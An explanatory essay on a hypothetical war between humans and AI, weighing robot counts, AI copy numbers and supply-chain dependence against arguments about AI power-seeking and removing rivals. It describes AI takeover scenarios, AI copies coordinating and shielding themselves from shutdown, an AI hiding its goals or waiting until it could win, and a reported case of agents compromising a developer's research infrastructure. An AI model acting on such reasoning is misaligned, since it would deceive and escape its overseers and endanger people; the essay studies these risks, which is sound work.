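# War between humans and AI: whether numbers would decide it, and whether an AI would try to eliminate its rivals

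## The two claims and the terms they use

A war between humans and AI is a hypothetical conflict in which humanity and AI systems use sustained, large-scale violence against each other. The worry behind it, that machines might escape human control, is older than modern AI. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised it. Experts still disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

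Arguments about a war between humans and AI often rest on two claims. The first is that humans would win because there are billions of people and few robots. The second is that an AI system pursuing a goal would conclude that it should remove anyone able to stop it. The first claim is about ability and the second is about motive. People often answer the second with the first, but whether an AI could win a war doesn't establish whether it would want to fight one.

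### Ability and motive

One can argue about either question without taking a view on the other. Holden Karnofsky does this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he considers only whether the attempt could succeed. He discusses motive in a separate essay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares powerful AI to a new country of 50 million geniuses in a datacentre. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would.

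*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) bases its taxonomy on a similar split. It divides the argument that AI threatens humanity into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. This split differs slightly from the one between ability and motive, because the second premise could be false even if a powerful AI set out to destroy humanity, provided people stopped it in time.

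Crossing ability with motive gives four cases.

| | The AI has a reason to attack | The AI has no reason to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI could win** | Humanity faces defeat unless people avoid building such a system or deny it the chance. | Peace lasts for as long as the AI's goals and circumstances give it no reason to fight. |
| **The AI could not win** | An attack fails, perhaps after killing many people, or the AI waits. | War is unlikely to start from the AI's side. Misuse and accidents remain possible. |

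An AI able to win a war may have no reason to fight one. Its goals might not clash with anything people want, or it might get most of what it wants by trading. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that most conflicts do not end in war, since fighting destroys things that both sides could have used. Even then, people's safety would depend more on the AI's goals and circumstances than on their own strength, and developers cannot yet set those goals reliably. Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, an open scientific problem.

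An AI with a reason to fight may be unable to win, in which case it would often do better to wait. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, compares this to a population that is ready for revolution but mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance. If the comparison holds, years without an attack would be weak evidence about the motives of AI systems that could not yet win.

The claims are logically independent, but whether ability and motive are independent in practice is more contested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of speakers' arguments about AI risk, reports disagreement about this. Some optimists argue that any AI clever enough to bring down the world could also reason well about right and wrong, so its motives would be harmless. The standard reply is philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,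 states roughly as the view that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because a system can reason well about ethics and still not act on its conclusions.

Other optimists trace the urge to dominate to natural selection, which AI systems never went through. That would remove one source of the urge, but AI systems might still get it from training, since Amodei notes that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing in their training data. The argument also doesn't address the second claim, under which an AI would attack because attacking is useful, even if it had no urge to dominate.

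An AI system's ability depends partly on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: the capabilities to undermine it, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. A model with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as starting new copies of itself. Propensity is a more cautious term for roughly what motive means here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as how often and why AI systems use such capabilities, and researchers can measure at least the "how often" without guessing what a system wants.

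### Systems, robots and copies

An AI system is software that can perceive, plan and act. It needs computers to run on but doesn't need a body. A robot is a machine that acts physically, whether or not an advanced AI system directs it, so a factory arm that repeats one movement is a robot. A copy is one running instance of an AI system, and many copies can run at once from the same trained model. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies, each able to work alone or with the others.

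These distinctions matter because the first claim is about the number of robots. The number of AI copies could differ greatly from that, and Karnofsky argues that AI systems could come to outnumber humans without having bodies. An AI also does not need its own robot to affect the physical world. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give directions to people.

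Goldstein allows that "the AI" in such a war could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies acting together, or a corporation or government made up of different AI systems. He does not think AI systems would need their own state to fight a war. They might fight a civil war inside a human state, possibly as loosely coordinated guerrillas.

### Goals and rivals

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is well described as choosing actions because they advance some objective. Karnofsky's example, in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, is the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated where each move might lead and favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. In that sense it aimed at checkmate, though it didn't need to desire checkmate as a person desires food. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly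 specified objective can produce catastrophic behaviour without hostility, so whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Deep Blue had one narrow objective, whereas Amodei says current models are poorly described as having a single, coherent goal.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, such as getting money or staying in operation, is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. A machine whose final goal is to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to avoid destruction, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is destroyed. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals.

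Tarsney makes the thesis precise by drawing final goals at random. He represents an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and he chooses the function without favouring any outcome in advance. He starts from the informal idea that an instrumental goal is convergent if a rational agent with randomly drawn final goals is more likely than not to pursue it. This is a claim about what we could predict if we knew nothing about an agent's final goals. Tarsney stresses that it doesn't show that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

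A rival is any agent, human or AI, able to stop or hinder another agent's pursuit of its goal. Being powerful is not enough to make someone a rival. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the order, yet none hinders the others. If they want different toppings and refuse to give in, one person can be sure of getting the pizza they want only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

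The second claim concerns removal, the harshest way an agent can deal with a rival. Removal means destroying the rival, which permanently ends its ability to interfere. Disempowerment takes away the rival's power but lets it live. Containment reduces the threat without destroying the rival, for example through deterrence, defence or a deal.

Much of the literature argues for disempowerment, which falls short of removal. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a capable system might rationally conclude that it should gain control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the people who might turn it off. An argument for removal must also show that destroying people would serve the AI better than holding power over them. Even the argument for disempowerment must show that an agent would actually seek power as well as find it useful, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*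 (2026) treats these as separate claims.

Choosing between removal and containment requires strategic reasoning, which Goldstein describes as the ability to predict what other agents will decide and use those predictions in one's own plans. An AI that disabled its off switch without considering how its operators would respond would be goal-directed but not strategic. The skills involved include planning, deception, understanding what others believe and want, and awareness of one's own situation. Goldstein judges that AI systems already have many of these skills.

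### Why the AI's power matters to both questions

Goldstein confines his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems could have goals that conflict with people's and still pose little risk. Much stronger ones would lose hardly anything by fighting, and he compares them to humans stepping on ant-hills, a case to which strategic models of conflict don't apply. He describes the range in between as wide, including systems that could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism but would still face difficult decisions about how to treat humanity.

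To judge who would win, we have to compare whole sides. A single copy of an AI might match a skilled person while all the copies together fall far short of humanity or exceed it, depending on how many are running and what they control. We therefore distinguish between AI that is collectively weaker than humanity, comparable to it, or far above it.

If AI is weaker than humanity, the ability question is easy to answer, and the motive question matters mainly in case the AI later grows stronger. Current systems appear to be weaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the evidence so far as being about specific component capabilities, not as showing that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

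If AI is comparable to humanity, both questions are open. Either side could lose, and even the winner would suffer major losses, so an AI's reasons for attacking would depend heavily on its alternatives. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence least informative in this case. When there are many powerful parties, none can hope for anything like absolute power, and reaching for it is risky, knowing that power is generally useful may tell us little about what an AI will do.

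If an AI were far more powerful than humanity, its ability to eliminate its rivals would no longer be in doubt, and its motive would change too. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He shows that an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) could do no better than to have absolute power, and that coming close would be nearly as attractive. Most such agents would therefore be tempted to seek it, unless doing so had serious drawbacks or their prospects without it were already very good. Human threats might not be a serious enough drawback. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

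The second claim, however, is about removing those able to stop the AI, and people facing an AI far more capable than they are might no longer be able to stop it. They would then hardly count as rivals, unless they could build another AI that was one. Such an AI might still destroy humanity, but out of indifference, as people step on ant-hills, or because it had a use for the same resources. The second claim would not explain either case.

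### What it would mean to lose

Discussions of AI catastrophe often use one word for quite different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but have no meaningful influence over the long-term future and no realistic way to regain it. Each endpoint needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could cause severe disruption is far from showing that it could cause extinction.

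"Loss of control" is an even looser term. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without a war. People could hand over one decision after another until they reached that point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption.

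For a war, the most useful definition of defeat is Karnofsky's on Cold Takes, that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. It excludes a gradual, peaceful loss of control. The choice of definition makes a large difference to the first claim, because large numbers are a good defence against extinction but a weaker one against subjection. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that wiping out the species would not be easy, because people live across the globe in very different circumstances and some might adapt to almost any disaster. A conqueror, however, could subject humanity without reaching every last person.

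The second claim, by contrast, is that an AI would try to eliminate its rivals, which for humans means killing them. An AI could therefore win a war by disempowering people without doing what this claim predicts.

Who would win depends on how much numbers matter in war, and on whether the relevant count is of robots, copies of the AI or the resources behind them. Whether an AI would attack depends on how the losses and risks of removing a rival compare with those of containing it, and on whether a deal could hold while the balance of power shifts. Experiments on how current AI models treat rivals offer some evidence about motive, though the models tested could not yet win such a war.

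## The case that humans would win because robots are few and depend on people

To defeat humanity, AI systems would have to act in the physical world, destroying or seizing the things people fight with while keeping their own computers running. The argument for a human victory is that they lack the means to do this. Robots are few, most are clumsy, and both robots and AI systems depend on human workers for electricity and spare parts. The argument is strongest when it combines all three points, because an AI that solved one problem would still face the others. With a million more robots, for example, it would still need someone to repair them.

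### How many robots there are

Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape, which helps them use doors, tools and vehicles designed for people. Companies sold only about 7,000 of them worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body cited in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The federation counts robots that look human and work autonomously in places built for people, with or without legs, but excludes consumer and military models. Research institutions and companies that wanted data for training AI models bought many of the 7,000. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, are testing a handful or at most a few dozen per plant.

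Other counts are higher. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites a report that put China's shipments alone at about 14,400 in 2025, or 84.7% of the global total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. The federation's figure also looks low beside the company accounts Liao quotes. Two Chinese makers, Unitree and UBTECH, recorded almost 6,300 sales between them, which would leave only about 700 for all other companies worldwide. The federation excludes consumer models, which may explain part of the gap. Some of it could also come from counting at different stages, since Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold.

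The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports worldwide figures of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The highest count, which Liao reports from the head of a national industry group, is more than 40,000 for China, or 97% of the world total. The group did not disclose how it counted.

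These disagreements hardly affect the argument about war. Even by the highest counts for both periods, manufacturers shipped about 58,000 humanoids in eighteen months, or one for every 140,000 people.

Sources also differ on how the robots are used. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that more than 70% of shipments in the first half of the year were for industrial and commercial uses. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites Counterpoint's estimate that more than 60% went to entertainment, data collection or research. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform at paid events.

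Industrial robots are far more common. Factories had a record 5 million in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But most are mechanical arms fixed in one place, so an AI that took over a welding arm, for example, could only weld what came within reach. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow scripted routines or are remotely controlled by human operators.

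People outnumber robots even in factories. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). Even in Western Europe, there were about 37 employees for each robot.

There are about 1,600 people for each industrial robot, but that ratio overstates humans' advantage because most people are not fighters. The world's armed forces have roughly 20 million people on active duty, which is still about four soldiers for each industrial robot and more than 300 for each recently shipped humanoid.

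Military drones are the main exception to the claim that robots are few. Ukraine and Russia have each been building more than a million small ones a year. Far fewer exist at any moment than that rate suggests, because many are single-use weapons and others are soon lost. Human crews launch most of them and either steer them or choose their targets, so at present they strengthen human armies. An AI would have to take them over, or persuade their crews to cooperate, before it could use them.

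### What robots can do

A small force can beat a larger one if it is good enough, so the argument also depends on how capable robots are. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures fairly directly how well general-purpose language models can control a human-shaped body. Nine models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, on ten household and light industrial tasks. A model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

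The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way, and Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

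The robots consistently had trouble grasping objects. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

A separate controller also kept the robot balanced for the models. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. To control a humanoid, the models still need a pretrained policy, a separately trained program that turns commands into movements.

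Models built for robotics do better, at least on narrow jobs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced one called Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time and corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

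That is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but a 4% failure rate adds up over a long job. A robot that has a 96% chance of success at each step and cannot recover from a mistake would complete a twenty-step repair only about 44% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its errors would do better, but DeepMind director Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult to eliminate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, adds that developers have to choose between high accuracy in particular situations and competence across many tasks.

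Factories are also easier for robots to work in than most places. According to the Hindustan Times article, building a robot that performs a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than building one that performs it once, and harder still if the robot must work outdoors or among dust or grease. One reason is what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Robots learn movements quickly in simulation, where they can repeat them many times, but then perform them like a blindfolded gymnast. An unexpected kerb can make them fall, and in a war people would deliberately put obstacles in their way.

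However, these results are better evidence of how well robots could do civilian work than of how well machines could fight, since a drone can carry a bomb without hands. Clumsy hands are a greater handicap away from the fighting, where someone has to replace cables, repair pumps and mine ore.

Some of the clumsiness may also come from the software that connects the model to the robot, which developers could fix without a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let Astra adjust its movement speeds and send several commands in each response. It succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes, which is still slow for three bottles.

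A robot's skill may also depend on a distant computer. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses. People could therefore disable such a robot without going near it, by cutting its connection or shutting down the data centre.

### What an AI needs from people

A data centre would not run for long if everyone who supports it disappeared. It needs a constant supply of electricity, and many power stations need regular fuel deliveries and staff to deal with faults. Backup generators usually hold enough fuel for a few days at most. Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the machines will shut down to avoid damage if the pumps and fans stop. Technicians replace failed parts. Making new parts requires factories, chemicals and metals, which in turn require mines, ships and roads, and people work at every stage.

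AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues from this dependence in a blog post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died today, the grid would fail and the AI would lose its power supply.

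Even if the AI kept the electricity on, its hardware would wear out. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI, at about five to seven years. Making the most advanced GPUs involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, can handle each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. So an AI that killed everyone today would probably be unable to replace its chips and would eventually stop running.

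One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to do all of this alone. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but argues that the AI could not be confident without trying, so it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still could not make a chip.

The AI could practise manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid first, but people would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It would also not be simple for the AI to enslave skilled workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts argues that it would need cooperation from all the relevant people, who are scattered around the world, and that getting this is harder than winning over a small group chosen for the purpose.

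An AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that such an AI probably has no long-term goals, and that this weakens the usual reason for expecting it to kill everyone. But AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to be able to survive and operate without human maintainers, according to a 2025 RAND study summarised by The Sociable, a technology news site. The study examined three ways AI might cause extinction, including engineered pathogens and gases that overheat the planet. In every case the AI would also need the objective of causing extinction, the ability to connect to key physical systems, and the ability to persuade. After releasing a pathogen, it would still have to reach isolated groups of survivors and kill them. It would need robots for that, or people willing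 to act for it, so the shortage of robots would again be a problem.

One limit of the argument from supplies is that it may underestimate how long an AI could last. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post complains that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions. Some are easy to find. With humanity gone, an AI could switch off most of the world's computers and keep their chips as spares, which might extend its supply well beyond the life of any one chip. Solar panels and batteries could power a few sites for years. In that time, the AI would only need to rebuild enough of the economy to keep expanding. This would still be a gamble, but the odds may be better than AI Impacts suggests.

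The argument also applies only to an AI that would kill everyone. An AI that only wanted to rule could keep engineers and miners at work, and would have good reason to. Its dependence on people would then protect their lives but not their freedom. To win a war by exploiting that dependence, people would have to cut power to data centres and refuse to repair them or supply them with chips. They would need to know which data centres to target, agree to act together, and accept the damage to hospitals, banks and everything else that uses the same machines. People also depend on AI, and they depend on it more as they hand over more work to it.

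### Whether an AI could wait

This argument describes conditions in 2026, and an AI too weak to win could wait while people built more robots. How fast their numbers might grow is a separate question, but their skills are improving quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the creator of a set of household tasks meant to be beyond the reach of existing robots. Robots passed them within months. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras and more video demonstrations, although he had thought these tasks would require a sense of force.

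Google DeepMind's models show a similar pace. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 at the end of July. Less than four months later, Gemini Robotics 2.5 had success rates 30% to 100% higher in laboratory tests, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, predicts in the Hindustan Times article that a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself in less than two years. Founders of robotics companies have an incentive to be optimistic, and assembling a robot from finished parts is much easier than making its chips and motors. Still, if he is even roughly right, the shortages of robots and of skilled hands could ease at the same time.

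People might do most of this work for the AI. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Partners With Agile Robots to Embed Gemini Robotics* reports that the two companies' research partnership is aimed first at work in electronics factories, car plants, data centres and logistics. AI depends on people for some of these jobs. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot and any device connected to the internet. It says that slow thinking and internet delays still hold them back, but that both problems are probably solvable.

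This weakens AI Impacts' point about detection. An AI secretly building a chip factory would alarm people, but if companies automate existing factories to save money, an AI can gain the same experience through what looks like ordinary business.

But people can also use the time an AI spends waiting to improve how they check AI systems' goals and to practise shutting down data centres. Unless the AI can ensure that its successors share its goals, it may also lose its chance by waiting, because developers retrain models and replace them with newer ones whose goals may differ.

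An AI would also need robots to run its whole supply chain before it could do without people. If robots ran the power stations, data centres and chip factories but people still made one essential chemical, those people could halt the rest once stocks ran out. The last few steps that still need people are therefore worth watching, and RAND's condition about human maintainers could serve as a warning sign. A government could require human crews to stay in control of some of these steps, even after robots became cheaper. This would protect people only while the AI could not take over those steps before its stocks ran out.

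It is much less certain that people would keep their role in the supply chain than that they could. Each company saves money by automating its own part of the chain, but the resulting loss of human leverage affects everyone. No single decision would make AI self-sufficient, so there may never be an obvious moment to object. Waiting would favour humanity only if people treated their role as a safeguard and paid to keep it, perhaps for decades and with no sign that any AI was planning an attack.

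## The case that AI systems could come to outnumber humans

A shortage of robots would protect people less if AI systems were numerous, and copying software is far quicker than building a robot. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity, because they could soon rival its population and resources. Earlier arguments had mostly relied on a single AI far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky compares his scenario to a vast number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

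### Karnofsky's arithmetic

The argument starts from the fact that training a model, which happens once, takes vastly more computing power than running one copy afterwards. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer trains the first system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. In his figures, adapted from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run about 300 million copies for a year.

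That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky estimates that it equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

The number of copies of an AI that could run at once would depend on how long training took. If it took a year, the computers used for training could then run 300 million copies. Finishing in three months would require four times as many computers, which could then run 1.2 billion.

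Karnofsky thinks this starting population could quickly grow to billions of copies. Copies that did skilled work could earn money to rent more computers, which would run more copies. They could also research ways to run on less computing power, so the same computers could run more of them.

A modest version of the second process already exists. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026). The same budget can then run 25% more copies. The first process has a firmer limit, because companies can buy computers only as fast as factories make them, and those factories still depend on people.

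### What recent data imply

Karnofsky was estimating the compute needed by a system that did not exist. Companies now run AI on a large scale, so we can start from real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If each copy used as much compute as Karnofsky assumed, those chips would support about 1.2 million copies around the clock, less than half a percent of his figure. The gap is mainly due to the training run he assumed, 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take the same chips about 270 years.

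Epoch AI prefers to count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It estimates that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But models often use more tokens than a person would. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

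Combining the two methods gives a best estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range matches Karnofsky's figure, but the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post on 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. The two estimates disagree more than the similar totals make it seem, because the first covers only OpenAI, which runs part of the world's AI. Both are far smaller than the working-age population of 5 billion.

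The number of AI workers may not stay tiny. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, in *The plunging price of thought* (2026), found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing also roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If both trends continued, 7 million AI workers at GPT-5's level would become about 180 million after one year and nearly 5 billion after two. But the fall in cost applies to a fixed level of performance. Developers can spend the savings on better, more expensive models, so the best model at any time could have far fewer copies.

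OpenAI's use of its own models gives some idea of what the best models cost to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and that the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. The average was therefore at least $3,200. A Russian news report on the same data, *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026), adds that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. These figures imply a list price of at least $70 per hour of agent time, similar to the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer. Running 300 million such agents for eight hours a day would cost more than $60 trillion a year, about half of the world's economic output. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list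 prices, but they would have to be far lower to make a population of that size affordable today.

AI systems already outnumber people in OpenAI's research organisation if we count hours worked. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents ran for fewer hours than people worked until June 2026. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many, and the ratio was higher still in October. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a researcher's. In October, agents completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the months before September, more than half of their successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention.

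### Whether human-level AI would be cheap to run

Karnofsky's argument depends on running costs being low compared with training costs, which was a safer assumption in 2022. Reasoning models, which have since become common, use more computing power per answer because they work through a problem at length first. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) applies this to Karnofsky's argument. The most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task, and if the first human-level systems cost as much, a takeover by a swarm of copies would be much less plausible.

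The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects a rapid increase in inference to reduce the impact of the first human-level models. He notes that if each copy needs 100 times as much computing power, a developer can run only a hundredth as many. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would shrink to 3 million. Ord also points out that a developer can't spread this cost over more customers, as it can with training, because it must pay again for every answer.

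But developers can also use long reasoning during training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a developer can let a model think for longer, collect its improved answers and train a model on them. This makes training more expensive, but the resulting model may need less time to think. That would widen the gap between training and running costs, and so increase the number of copies.

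Falling prices weaken the objection too. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the decline would offset a hundredfold increase in less than two years, and a $3,000 task would cost about $18 after two years. Expensive reasoning seems more likely to delay a population explosion than to prevent one. The delay would still be valuable, because people could study a small number of human-level systems before there were hundreds of millions.

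### Speed and coordination

The number of copies may understate how powerful AI systems would be. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an explainer by specialists and volunteers, argues that they would also think faster and coordinate better than people. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who notes that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. Digital minds might eventually run so fast that people would look as still as plants to them.

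This comparison is misleading for current models, which perform hundreds of billions of operations to produce one token. The estimate by 01.me implies a speed of 100 tokens a second, about 12 times the rate of human thought that Epoch AI assumes. But GPT-5 used so many tokens that, at that speed, it would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours to finish a software task that takes a person an hour.

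Future models could be much faster, but running each copy faster leaves computing power for fewer copies. A copy that runs ten times as fast needs roughly ten times as much computing power per second, so the same computers do about the same total amount of work. In a war, the extra speed would let the AI react first. It could also work through the night.

The coordination argument is that numbers help only those who can act together. Copies of one AI model should find this easier than people, who have diverse motives, because the copies reason in the same way. Each copy might predict what the others would decide, so AISafety.info suggests that they could make joint plans without communicating. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar future in which up to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, so that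 about ten minds in effect decide almost everything.

However, copies that think alike may still want different things. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a house, one for the buyer and the other for the seller. If each cares about getting its own client a good price, their goals conflict even though they reason identically. Predicting each other would help them foresee the conflict but wouldn't remove it. Copies would be natural allies only if they cared about the same outcome, such as the survival of their shared model. Whether training produces such goals is an open question.

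Copies would also have difficulty trusting each other. A copy that received a proposal to rebel would have to work out whether it came from another copy or from a person running a test. Reliable ways for copies to check each other's intentions might also help people check those intentions. The copies' similarity could be a weakness, since a test that revealed one copy's plans would probably work on the rest. If the copies came from rival developers' models, they would also have to form an alliance.

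Karnofsky mostly assumes that AI systems would coordinate. He says they would have many ways to communicate, which is plausible, but communicating is much easier than agreeing to take a dangerous risk together. Humans face the same problem and often handle it badly, but they already have governments and armies for acting together, and an open attack on everyone would give them an unusually strong reason to do so.

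### Whether people could switch the copies off

Copies exist only while computers run them, so people could respond to an attack by shutting down the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them could find a way to protect itself from shutdown.

He calls his account of how this might happen speculative, and it depends heavily on the systems having already coordinated. How early people act also matters. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. A developer can therefore switch off part of its own operations when it sees a problem, but shutting down AI everywhere would be far harder, partly because many organisations might doubt that the threat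 was real.

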